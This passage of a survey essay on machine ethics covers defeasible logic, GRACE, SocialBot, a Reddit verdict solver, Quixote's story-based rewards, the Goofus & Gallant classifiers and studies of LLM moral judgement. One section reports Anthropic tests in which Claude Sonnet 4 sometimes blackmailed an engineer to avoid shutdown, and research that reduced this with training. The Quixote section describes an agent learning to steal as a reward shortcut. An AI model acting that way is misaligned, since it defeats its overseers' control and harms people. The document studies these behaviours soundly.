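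Some of the pressures also change the facts of the case. In the example about the special feature, an executive privately authorises an exception and promises to take full responsibility, so an employee who goes ahead is arguably following a superior's decision. Gemma 3 gave this kind of reason for breaking a hiring norm, whereas GPT-4.1 required a formal decision from the organisation. If the deli's manager has told the cashier to serve the diabetic customer first, it is debatable whether doing so breaks the rule.

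## Verdicts derived from written rules

A rule such as "no cutting in line, except in a medical emergency" is easy to state in English but awkward to express in ordinary logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. If "nobody may cut in line" implies that a diabetic customer must wait, that conclusion still holds after we add the premise that the customer is having a medical emergency. Adding another rule that lets the customer go first would create a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Whoever writes the rule could try to list every exception in advance, but nobody can foresee them all.

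*Defeasible* logics allow new information to cancel a conclusion. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) explains that they suit norms because norms depend on context and newer ones can override older ones. A system built on such a logic still finds the relevant norms and then reaches a verdict, but its norms are written rules, and it calculates the verdict instead of using a trained classifier.

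### Proving that an action is permissible

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, an early statement of the logical approach, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible. The proofs would use a *deontic logic* (a logic of obligation and permission) chosen by humans. If the robots could not settle a question, they would stop and consult people.

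In their example, one hospital robot could switch off a patient's life support to provide organs for five other people, and a second robot could delay another patient's expensive painkiller to save money. The researchers wrote four ethical codes and checked whether each one guaranteed the best outcome, in which both patients get proper care. Only the code that forbids both actions guarantees it.

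People made most of the moral judgements here when they ranked the outcomes and wrote a code against both harmful actions. The proof shows that the code does what they wanted, which is still useful for a machine that can kill someone. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that software can pass every test and fail later, whereas a proof covers all the cases its assumptions describe.

They admit to three problems. Proofs in expressive logics can be slow, although they expected theorem provers to cope with the four million or so formulas that a hospital might need. The method is also useless wherever people cannot write down a code. The remaining problem is what to do after somebody has already broken a rule, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned into a paradox in 1963:

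1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If Jones doesn't perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Jones doesn't perform the surgery.

All four statements can be true together. But in standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both obligations at once, so the statements contradict each other even though they describe an ordinary situation.

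This is a bigger problem for judging stories than for controlling robots that follow norms, because many disputes begin after someone has broken a norm. In the punching story, the question is what the narrator may do once the friend has stolen from them.

### How a priority settles a conflict

The philosopher John Horty's *default logic* handles exceptions by ranking rules. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) build on this logic in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. Their architecture, GRACE, separates moral rules from the rest of an AI agent. One module derives the permitted kinds of action from the rules, the agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else.

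Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that runs on a language model. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Two rules apply:

$$\text{private}(X) \rightarrow \text{protect}(X) \qquad\qquad \text{foreseeable harm}(X) \rightarrow \text{report}(X)$$

The patient's location is private, but an effective report to the emergency services has to include it. The assistant can't follow both the privacy rule and the reporting rule, and the reporting rule has a higher priority.

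Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out how Horty's logic uses that priority. It considers every possible set of rules the agent might follow and sorts the rules relative to each set:

- A rule is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set.
- It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions imply the opposite of what it requires.
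- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority requires something incompatible with it.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set is acceptable only if its members are exactly the binding rules. With two rules there are four sets to check.

| Rules the assistant might follow | Rules that turn out to be binding | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
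| Neither | Reporting | No |
| Privacy | None | No |
| Reporting | Reporting | Yes |
| Both | None | No |

The assistant must therefore report the danger. Without the priority, following only the privacy rule would also be acceptable, and the logic would give two answers. If the patient mentions only the park, only the privacy rule is triggered, and it applies as usual. The priority thus creates an exception to the obligation to protect private data without changing the rule itself.

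A reason can also fail because it is removed altogether, not just because a stronger one outweighs it. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) describe somebody who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and finds Max drowning on the way. The promise is still a reason to go to lunch, but the need to rescue Max outweighs it, which philosophers call *rebutting*. Removing a reason is called *undercutting*. If Eric says that Tweety is a bird and you then learn that Eric can't tell birds from other things, you have lost your reason to believe him, even though nothing suggests that Tweety isn't a bird.

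Both kinds of defeat matter for blame. A norm against violence might rebut the narrator's appeal to the theft, and learning that the friend had only borrowed the money would undercut it.

### Learning rules from objections

GRACE's rules don't all have to exist in advance. In the full version of the example, the assistant starts with the privacy rule and a rule to follow the patient's wishes. Neither requires a report, so it does nothing when it reads the message about self-harm. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable danger. The system then adds the reporting rule and ranks it above every rule triggered in that case.

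This way of correcting a machine is appealing because the adviser only has to say what it should have done and why. But the assistant has to fail a patient before it learns the rule, and a single objection creates a very general priority. As written, the new rule overrides privacy for any foreseeable harm, however small, until someone objects again.

Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The wishes rule now conflicts with the reporting rule, and neither has priority because the wishes rule wasn't triggered in the earlier case. The written rules therefore give no verdict on the most contested question in the example. The logic permits either course, and the underlying language model chooses one. Baum and colleagues' earlier system picked one at random.

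The reporting rule is triggered and ranks above the privacy rule, so it defeats the privacy rule even if the assistant decides not to report. The assistant could then respect the patient's wish and still have no formal obligation to keep their location private. The designers would presumably not want this, but they could miss it if they read each rule separately.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a working agent of this kind. It delivers packages across a bridge in a simple simulated world, where it can push people into the water or rescue those who have fallen in. It learned from case-by-case feedback to recognise both situations and act on the resulting obligations. But the feedback came from a program that already contained rules, so the experiment didn't test whether people's objections would produce sensible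 rules. Dargasz also discusses the criticism that the approach neglects consequences and their probabilities. Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated GRACE as a whole but plan studies with human overseers.

### Norms taught in conversation

People often change the norms they want others to follow. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, imagine a woman who forbids an AI agent to share her medical records, then marries and allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. Their system stores each statement as a *norm frame*, which records the context, the behaviour and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or forbidden. It resolves conflicts by comparing how much the statements cover and, in some cases, when they were made.

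| Karli's statements | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A ban on sharing her records, then permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions | The permission creates an exception to the ban |
| A duty to tell her children about her health, then a ban on sharing her records | The ban cancels the duty |
| Permission to share her records and a ban on telling her husband about her prescriptions, in either order | The ban creates an exception to the permission |
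| Permission to share her records and a ban on upsetting her husband, in either order | The agent may share them unless doing so would upset him |

The system also needs a default for matters Karli hasn't mentioned. It can treat everything as forbidden until she permits it, which suits private information, or as permitted until she forbids it, which suits walking and sitting.

Olson and colleagues prove that the system never infers that an act is both permissible and impermissible. This guarantee is weak if the default is to forbid, because "impermissible" then just means that the system can't prove the act permissible, so the two answers exclude each other by definition. The proofs about which statement takes precedence in each kind of conflict are more informative.

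They also built a chatbot, SocialBot, and tested it on 1,536 short artificial dialogues about sharing people's likes and dislikes. It answered every one correctly, which is good evidence that the program follows its rules but weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean. In one dialogue, Plato says not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that the chatbot may share his juice preferences. SocialBot's correct answer to Socrates is that it can't say, but some speakers would have meant the second statement as an exception to the first.

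SocialBot considers the norms of only one person at a time, so it couldn't judge a dispute in which two people appeal to different norms. It also treats obligations as permissions. For example, the norm "You must share my health conditions with my children" allows the agent to share them but never prompts it to do so.

GRACE and SocialBot both use logic but learn rules from people, so using logic doesn't make a system purely top-down or protect it from bad teachers. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a system which gets all its norms from data can be right only by luck. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abusive views from Twitter users within a day. Olson wants systems to justify learned norms by tracing them to moral first principles, and calls this the "norm grounding problem". This differs from the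 sense of norm grounding that means linking events to norms.

The proposed test is to train a system on ordinary judgements, then on the same judgements reversed. The reversal should change its verdicts on conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but not its verdict on killing. SocialBot has no such fixed principles, which is reasonable as long as each user decides only about their own information. Olson concedes that somebody has to choose the first principles, so they too may depend on whose views the designers trust.

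### A Reddit system that weighs comments

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, combine written rules with a language model to judge posts from the forum behind Scruples. Their system needs both a post and its comments, and is meant to replace the forum's practice of adopting the top-rated comment's verdict. They chose 600 posts that had at least 50 comments each and on which opinion was closely divided, mainly over whether the narrator was in the wrong.

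GPT-5.1 reads each comment and records four yes-or-no features: whether the narrator caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also scores the comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, use of ethical principles, fairness and freedom from bias. These scores give the comment two weights:

$$W_{\text{logic}} = (\text{justification} + \text{deliberation}) \times \text{freedom from bias}$$

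$$W_{\text{ethic}} = (\text{principles} + \text{fairness}) \times \text{freedom from bias}$$

The logic weight applies to harm and intent, and the ethic weight applies to empathy and apology. Both range from 2 to 50, so an excellent comment can count 25 times as much as a terrible one. A MaxSAT solver called Z3 then finds the values of the four features that minimize the total weight of the comments contradicting them, and a fixed table converts those values into a verdict.

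| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Any | Any | Other wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Any | Narrator wrong |
| Yes | No | At least one | Nobody wrong |
| Yes | No | Neither | Everybody wrong |

The system changed the forum's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%, most often from "other wrong" to "narrator wrong". In one case, the narrator called an autistic person a creep and slammed a door. Many commenters excused this because the narrator's sister had been intrusive, but the system gave more weight to well-argued comments about the avoidable harm.

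### Whether the solver makes the verdicts consistent

Munir and colleagues say that the solver enforces logical consistency across the comments. But they add no *hard constraints*, meaning conditions that every solution must meet, and nothing else connects the four features. Saying that there was harm costs the total weight of the comments that deny it, and saying that there was none costs the total weight of the comments that assert it. The solver therefore chooses "harm" whenever

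$$\sum_{\text{comments asserting harm}} W_{\text{logic}} \;>\; \sum_{\text{comments denying harm}} W_{\text{logic}}$$

and does the same calculation separately for each of the other features. This is four weighted majority votes, which a spreadsheet could count. In Delphi's hybrid, by contrast, MaxSAT had explicit conflicts between judgements to resolve.

The weighting makes it harder for many bad arguments to outweigh a good one, but doesn't prevent it. In the researchers' own example, one expert comment has a weight of 50 and ten poor comments have a weight of 5 each. They say the solver will favor the expert comment, but the ten poor comments also add up to 50, so the result is a tie and the solver could return either answer. With an eleventh, the poor comments would outweigh the expert one.

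Voting on each feature separately can produce a verdict that no comment supports. Suppose, for example, that three comments have equal weight.

| Comment | Harm | Intent | Empathy | Apology | Verdict from the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | No | No | Everybody wrong |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Narrator wrong |
| C | No | No | Yes | No | Other wrong |
| Majority on each feature | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nobody wrong |

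The system clears everyone, although every comment blames somebody. The four features in its result are consistent with each other, but so is any other combination, because the system has no rule that could exclude one.

Hard constraints would let the solver reason about how the claims fit together instead of deciding each by a separate vote. Suppose the comments asserting harm have a total weight of 40 and those denying it 60, while those asserting harmful intent have 70 and those denying it 30. Separate votes produce intent without harm, so the verdict is "other wrong". If a hard constraint said that intentional harm requires harm, the solution that overrides the least weight would accept both claims, overriding 90, and the verdict would become "narrator wrong". This particular constraint might be a bad idea, since people can intend harm and fail to cause it.

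The feature definitions raise a different difficulty because, as Munir and colleagues explain, "no harm" in the table means no *unjustified* harm. In the punching story, the friend was clearly hurt, so the verdict depends on whether the theft justified the punch. Under the table, the narrator is to blame for a deliberate punch if GPT-5.1 records harm, but not if it treats the harm as justified. A language model interpreting comments therefore answers the main moral question before the written rules apply.

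Each comment must also be coded yes or no for every feature, even those it doesn't mention. For apology, a "no" counts as evidence that the narrator didn't apologise. If GPT-5.1 usually codes comments that don't mention an apology as "no", a few commenters who noticed one could easily be outweighed by many who were discussing something else.

### What the 62% and 86% show

The researchers interpret the changed verdicts as a shift towards stricter and more principled judgement. They suggest that careful commenters notice what narrators leave out and that the system is less influenced by early, popular replies. Both explanations are plausible, but the table alone could cause much of the shift. It has no feature for provocation or the other person's conduct, so it assigns blame to the narrator for any intentional harm that GPT-5.1 doesn't treat as justified.

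The comparison also makes a high rate of change likely. Munir and colleagues call the forum's verdict a majority verdict, but they take it from the highest-scoring comment. They also chose posts on which commenters were divided. If a post is split evenly between two labels, picking one at random would contradict the top comment half the time. Without a simple count of the commenters' verdicts as a baseline, or a version with equal weights, we can't tell how much of the change came from the quality scores.

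The human check is more encouraging, since reviewers agreed with the system on 43 of 50 divided posts (86%). If the system also changed the forum's verdict on 62% of this sample, the reviewers could have agreed with the forum on at most 26 posts. That would be evidence that the system's verdicts were better than the top comment's, at least by the reviewers' standards.

With only 50 posts, though, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%, and only one person from a fairly homogeneous group reviewed each post. The reviewers couldn't see the forum's label or the extracted features, but the researchers don't say whether they could see the system's verdict. Agreement this high is surprising on posts chosen because people disagree about them, but it would be less surprising if the reviewers were shown a verdict and asked whether it was reasonable.

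### Rules compared with norm-grounded classifiers

Nobody has tested these systems and the norm-grounded classifiers on the same cases, so any comparison must rest mainly on their designs. The classifiers cover far more situations. Shen and colleagues' generator can produce a norm for almost any sentence, though the norm is sometimes wrong, while GRACE has nothing to apply until somebody supplies a rule. A default verdict for cases that no rule covers doesn't help much with blame. If the default is that an act is forbidden, the system condemns people for harmless acts that nobody thought to mention, and if the default is that an act is permitted, it clears people of unusual wrongs.

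The Reddit system avoids this by using only four broad features, so it can process any post with enough comments. But those features leave out betrayal, consent, history and differences in power, all of which can decide a dispute. Unlike the classifiers, the system also can't judge a new story before people have commented on it.

A written ranking of norms is public and resolves a given conflict the same way each time. Someone who thinks that patients' wishes should outweigh reporting can say so and change the ranking, whereas a trained classifier has no explicit ranking to change. But ranking individual rules is a crude way to represent how considerations combine. Two weaker reasons may together outweigh a stronger one, and Nair and Horty list this among the matters that existing logics of reasons handle inadequately or not at all. A classifier could in principle learn such combinations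 from examples.

Written rules are clearly better for explaining verdicts, at least once the system has its facts. In the therapy example, the reporting rule and its priority produced the obligation, and removing the priority changes the result. A reader can also trace the Reddit system's verdicts by checking the total weight on each side of each feature and looking up the row of the table. Neither explanation covers the earlier step, in which a program decides that a message reveals a foreseeable danger or that a comment describes harm.

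Translating sentences into logic takes much of the effort. SocialBot relies on a large hand-built store of concepts to work out, for instance, that juice is a drink, and it accepts only a limited range of sentences. Language models make translation much easier, but they can misread the words that logic depends on. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on simple inferences about what people must and may do. GPT-4o got 84.2% of 640 problems right without examples and 97.0% with one example of each kind of inference.

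Without examples, it accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 56.7% of the time, yet it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The benchmark's wording may explain some of these errors. One problem asks whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", and many people would say no, because "can choose to" suggests that it is optional. This ambiguity is also a problem for anyone translating ordinary speech into logic.

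The content of the statements also affected GPT-4o's score, though it should have made no difference. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when the statements fitted common sense and 72.3% when they didn't, as in a claim that nobody is obliged to care for their children. A translator with this tendency could turn an unusual rule into a more familiar one without flagging the change.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. GPT-5.1 is newer, and the Reddit system uses it to produce features and scores instead of formal inferences. Even so, when reviewers checked its output on 400 comments, they accepted only 81%. In 7% of the comments, it wrongly attributed something to the narrator, which can put the blame on the wrong person even if the system then applies the rules correctly.

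## Learning right and wrong from stories

Rule-based systems need somebody to state the rules, but people leave much of what they expect from one another unwritten. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed learning these expectations from stories. They hypothesised that a program able to understand a culture's stories could learn that culture's tacit values.

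*Computational Narrative Intelligence* (Riedl, 2016) argues that programs could learn values from stories. Human society has no user manual, but every culture has fables, novels and films whose protagonists mostly act on its values. Stories can also reveal what characters are thinking, which nobody can see by watching behaviour. But writers leave out what readers already know, and people tend to tell stories about unusual events. A news report about a bank robbery covers whatever made that robbery different, so a program could read many such reports without learning what most robberies have in common.

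One solution is to ask people for deliberately ordinary stories. This makes learning easier, but it leaves the hypothesis about a culture's own stories mostly untested.

### How Quixote turns stories into rewards

Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, trains an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, in a simulated world. In their main example, the agent has to bring medicine home from a pharmacy. If it earns a reward only for getting home with the medicine, it may learn to steal, because stealing takes fewer steps than buying. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe how Quixote uses stories to prevent this:

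1. People write short stories about the same activity.
2. A program groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "buy the medicine", and discards sentences that fit no group. It then works out the possible orders of events, which gives a graph of how the activity typically goes.
3. Quixote merges all the stories that the graph allows into a *trajectory tree*. Each path through the tree is one acceptable version of the errand.
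4. Quixote matches the events to actions in the simulated world and rewards the agent for any action that completes the next event on a path.
5. The agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in total.

In the pharmacy test, the reward for an action was

$$r = \begin{cases} 10 f & \text{if the action completes the next event} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *f* is the share of the stories that contain the event. Suppose, in a simplified example, that buying takes two actions (asking for the medicine and paying) while stealing takes one. If paying appears in 80% of the stories and asking earns nothing, buying scores −1 + 8 = 7 and stealing scores −1. Without the reward for paying, buying scores −2, so the agent steals.

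The tree also tracks the agent's place in the story. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for entering the pharmacy could walk in and out forever, collecting the reward each time.

### The pharmacy and the bank robbery

Harrison and colleagues wrote the 213 stories for the pharmacy test themselves, because other work had already tested the story-cleaning step. After 200,000 rounds of practice, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong medicine and went home. If both attempts to get a prescription failed, it bought a weaker medicine. The stories included all of these routes.

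The researchers then showed people replays of different agents and asked which looked more humanlike. Viewers chose Quixote's agent in 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing the medicine home, and chose the other agent in 20. When the other agent was modelled on human players, they chose Quixote's in 14 of 91 comparisons and the other in 42, and the rest were ties. This is decent evidence that stories make behaviour look more natural, but the researchers did not ask viewers whether the behaviour was right.

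The agent's good behaviour was also fragile. When the researchers deleted single events from the tree, most deletions did no harm, but the agent went back to stealing if the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either medicine. It could also learn to steal when a language program matched the event "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing the drugs and just picking them up. In a comment quoted on the forum page *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl acknowledged that Quixote hasn't learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal".

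Nothing in Quixote's method distinguishes a hero from a villain, although Georgia Tech's 2016 announcement describes the system as learning to act like a story's protagonist instead of its antagonist. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) trained Quixote on 60 crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery. In the paper's sample story, John shows the bank teller a gun and demands the money.

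Without the stories, an agent rewarded for John's escape with the money had him open the cash register, take the money and leave without dealing with anyone. Harrison and Riedl counted this as a failure because it didn't match any of the stories. With the stories, Quixote learned a more typical robbery. That suits games, which the researchers had in mind, but it shows that Quixote learns what usually happens in the stories it receives, so it learns good conduct only if somebody has chosen stories about good conduct. A later method, *Story Shaping* (2023), similarly uses stories to reward an agent for how it completes a task, either to teach social norms or to give a game character a persona.

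### The Goofus and Gallant classifiers

In *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so the boy's name shows whether an action is good or bad. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) published the final version of the study, with the same results.

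BERT did best, with an accuracy of 90.8%. XLNet, another pre-trained language model, scored 84.6%, and two older kinds of neural network scored 75.4% and 68.7%. Twenty people scored 81.8%, but BERT had trained on almost 700 sentences from the same comic. The researchers also asked the people whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which is a slightly different question from whether it is good. BERT's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it understood manners better.

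Frazier and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers could judge other kinds of story. They used plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies. The figures in the first row follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that the researchers report, but don't appear in the study.

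| Classifier | Comic | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives the more common label | about 51% | about 74% | about 63% |
| BERT, no training on the comic | 61.4% | 52.9% | 43.0% |
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8% | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6% | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, trained on the comic and then the new stories | | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, trained on the comic and then the new stories | | 83.8% | 83.9% |

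The researchers conclude that knowledge from the comic transfers well, but the transfer looks weaker in the first row. On *Plotto*, BERT was no more accurate than a program that ignores the text. It had still learned something, since its Matthews correlation was 0.34 on *Plotto* and 0.38 on science fiction, compared with 0.82 on the comic. This measure is 0 for a program that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. The large gains came only after training on labelled examples of the new stories.

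These tests also left out contested cases. Five people labelled each item. The researchers discarded a *Plotto* item if more than one person disagreed with the majority, and a science fiction item if anyone did. This removed 345 of 900 *Plotto* items and 355 of 800 science fiction items.

Frazier and colleagues point out two other limitations. The classifiers classify one sentence at a time, without using earlier events that could justify an action. Anyone could also swap the labels and train a classifier that labels Goofus's behaviour as right, which fits Olson's complaint about systems that get all their norms from data.

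### Naming the principle behind an action

A label of "good" or "bad" doesn't identify the norm that Goofus broke. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers looked at panels from the comic and described the principle involved in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 principles, such as politeness, patience and cooperation, and later merged these into eight.

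Both programs and people struggled to choose the same principle as the original workers. The table shows how often they ranked that principle first or in their top three.

| | 13 principles, first choice | 13 principles, top three | 8 principles, first choice | 8 principles, top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 32.3% | 52.9% | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| People | 13.9% | 36.9% | 23.5% | 49.0% |

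The classifier had the advantage of training on 617 examples sorted in the same way. The human scores depend on only one panel per principle, so a single odd example could have a large effect. Nobody put cleanliness first for the cleanliness panel, for instance. Still, the researchers' main explanation, that the principles overlap and people understand words such as "cooperation" differently, is convincing.

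Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, tried a fixed list instead. Their corpus has 1,387 texts, 819 of them with images, and a list of 27 values taken from an existing set of 54. Three crowd workers looked at each of 400 panels and picked the three values that fitted best. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54, which the researchers call moderate. The formula is

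$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If each worker had picked one value and all 27 were equally popular, chance agreement would be 1 in 27, or 3.7%. A kappa of 0.54 would then mean that two workers agreed about 56% of the time. The researchers don't explain how they handled three choices per worker. If they treated every value as a separate yes-or-no question, the same kappa would mean that two workers shared about 1.8 of their three choices, again assuming equal popularity.

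The comic is designed to make right and wrong obvious to children, and the workers agreed that Goofus had behaved badly. But they disagreed a lot about which value he had violated. The same action can uphold or violate several values. Someone who studies before watching television, for example, is both responsible and compliant.

Machidon and colleagues' annotators likewise gave different reasons for the same verdict. If developers accept only one norm as correct when they score a system, they will count many reasonable answers as mistakes, so a low score is weak evidence that the system has named a bad norm. It would be fairer to accept any of several norms, or to have the system predict how often people would choose each one.

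Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the workers' labels with GPT-4o's. They gave GPT-4o a description of the scene, the action, and whether the action followed or violated social norms, and had it pick two values. They ran it five times per panel and kept the most frequent answers. When people checked 100 of the results, they accepted at least one of the two values in 93% of cases and both in 61%.

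The 93% doesn't mean GPT-4o resolved the disagreement, because the reviewers only judged whether a suggested value was reasonable, while the crowd workers had to choose from 27. People can accept a value they would not have picked themselves. The new labels are more consistent partly because they all come from one model, and a classifier trained on them learns that model's tendencies.

BERT, trained on these labels, picked GPT-4o's first value 52.9% of the time and either of its two values 74.8% of the time. But BERT's input included whether the action was good or bad, so it chose a value after the verdict was given, which is the reverse of norm grounding. The corpus's good-or-bad classifiers don't use the values.

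A version of BERT trained on 832 of the texts scored 94.1%, but the best text classifier for the panels with images scored only 72.9% after training on 655. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the gap, since BERT reached 90.8% in the earlier study with a training set of similar size. Adding the images raised the score to 76.8%, but it's hard to know how much they would help a text classifier as accurate as the earlier one.

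### Fables and stories about AI

Later researchers have tested whether general language models can work out the lesson of a story, as Riedl and Harrison's hypothesis requires. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 fables and short stories and asked models to choose each one's moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf refuses to pay because the crane got its head back unharmed. The correct moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked, and one of the wrong options is "Gratitude can turn pain into promise".

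Larger models did well on this task, but even the best one contradicted its own answers about 20% of the time when the researchers rephrased the choices, for example as true-or-false questions. Newer models may be more consistent.

Some of the fables were ambiguous to people too. The researchers had to replace a moral or another option for 152 of them, and they updated morals that reflected outdated values. *Lessons Without Borders* (2026) cites psychological research which found that the lessons people draw from a story depend on the cultural narratives they know. A program's interpretation may likewise depend on the text it was trained on, so it may learn values that differ from those of the story's own culture.

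The best recent evidence that stories can change a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the model was partly drawing on science fiction about badly behaved AIs. They trained a model on new fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, they significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. In a larger experiment that also used documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

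This result supports the idea that stories can teach conduct beyond the situations they depict. It doesn't show that a program can discover a culture's tacit values, because a language model wrote the stories to fit principles that people had already stated. If the researchers are right about science fiction, the result also confirms the bank robbery's lesson that stories can teach bad behaviour as easily as good.

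Another of their experiments bears on Riedl's remark about stealing. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined to do something unethical reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples more often included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Quixote and the first comic classifiers learned from conduct alone. This result suggests that a system learns more from good conduct when it is also given the reasons, though the training examples were conversations and tasks rather than stories.

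### How story-based systems differ from norm-grounded ones

The table compares the two main story-based systems with Shen and colleagues' norm-supported model.

| | Quixote | Comic classifiers | Norm-supported model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What supplies the label | How often an event occurs in the stories | Which boy performs the action | Votes by forum members |
| Whether it states a norm | Never | Only in the later studies, through a separate classifier | Yes, several for each sentence |
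| Order of events | Built into the tree | Ignored beyond one sentence | Available from the full story |
| Motive | Ignored unless it changes the events | Used only if the sentence mentions it | Available if the story mentions it |

The comic's labels are clear and easy to obtain, but they reflect only one magazine's judgement, with no disagreement. Quixote's labels aren't moral judgements. Forum votes are messier, but they come from people who were asked who was wrong.

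Quixote uses the order of events most explicitly. It can learn that taking medicine after paying is different from taking it without paying, which a classifier given only "he took the medicine" cannot. But Quixote can't distinguish two people who do the same things for different reasons. If a diabetic customer and an impatient one both walk to the front of a queue, their stories follow the same path through the tree. Riedl saw access to characters' thoughts as an advantage of stories, but Quixote's rewards don't use those thoughts.

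Neither story-based system is designed for dilemmas. One example that was difficult for the 2025 classifier was "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera is bad and admitting it is good, but the classifier can give only one label. A norm generator could at least produce a norm for each action.

Quixote resolves a dilemma by how often each response appears in its stories. Suppose a friend steals in 60 stories, and the victim punches the friend in 40 and talks to them in 20. Under the pharmacy test's reward formula, the agent gets about 6.7 points for punching and 3.3 for talking, so it learns to punch if everything else is equal. The forum's votes can also favour the more common answer, but they show how many people think the punch was justified, while the story counts show only how many writers expected it to happen.

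## General language models that judge without a separate norm step

A general language model can judge a situation without a curated set of stories or a separate norm generator. Anyone can paste in the punching story, ask who was wrong, and get a verdict with reasons. On short, clear questions, the leading models already agree with the majority of people almost nine times in ten. A norm step is therefore worth adding only if it makes verdicts on harder cases more accurate or more stable, or gives people better grounds for trusting the reasons.

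### How often the verdicts change

There is plenty of room for more stability. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 stories posted to "Am I the Asshole" in early 2025. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each story in 11 ways:

- Three rewrites made a trivial edit, such as adding a sentence about the weather.
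- Two changed the viewpoint. One stayed in the first person but replaced the forum's jargon with "Am I at fault?", and the other turned the narrator into "the main person".
- Six added a cue meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

The researchers also varied how they asked for a judgement (the protocol). They usually asked for a verdict and then an explanation. In one variant they reversed that order, in another they moved the instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and in a third they supplied only the story.

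| Change | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (the model judged the same story three times) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | 10.8% |
| New viewpoint | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Story only, no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits had no more effect than repeating the question, but changing the viewpoint altered almost a quarter of the verdicts. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an action seems, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge. Still, 58% of the changes caused by rewriting switched the narrator between blamed and cleared, which is a lot for stories with the same central conflict.

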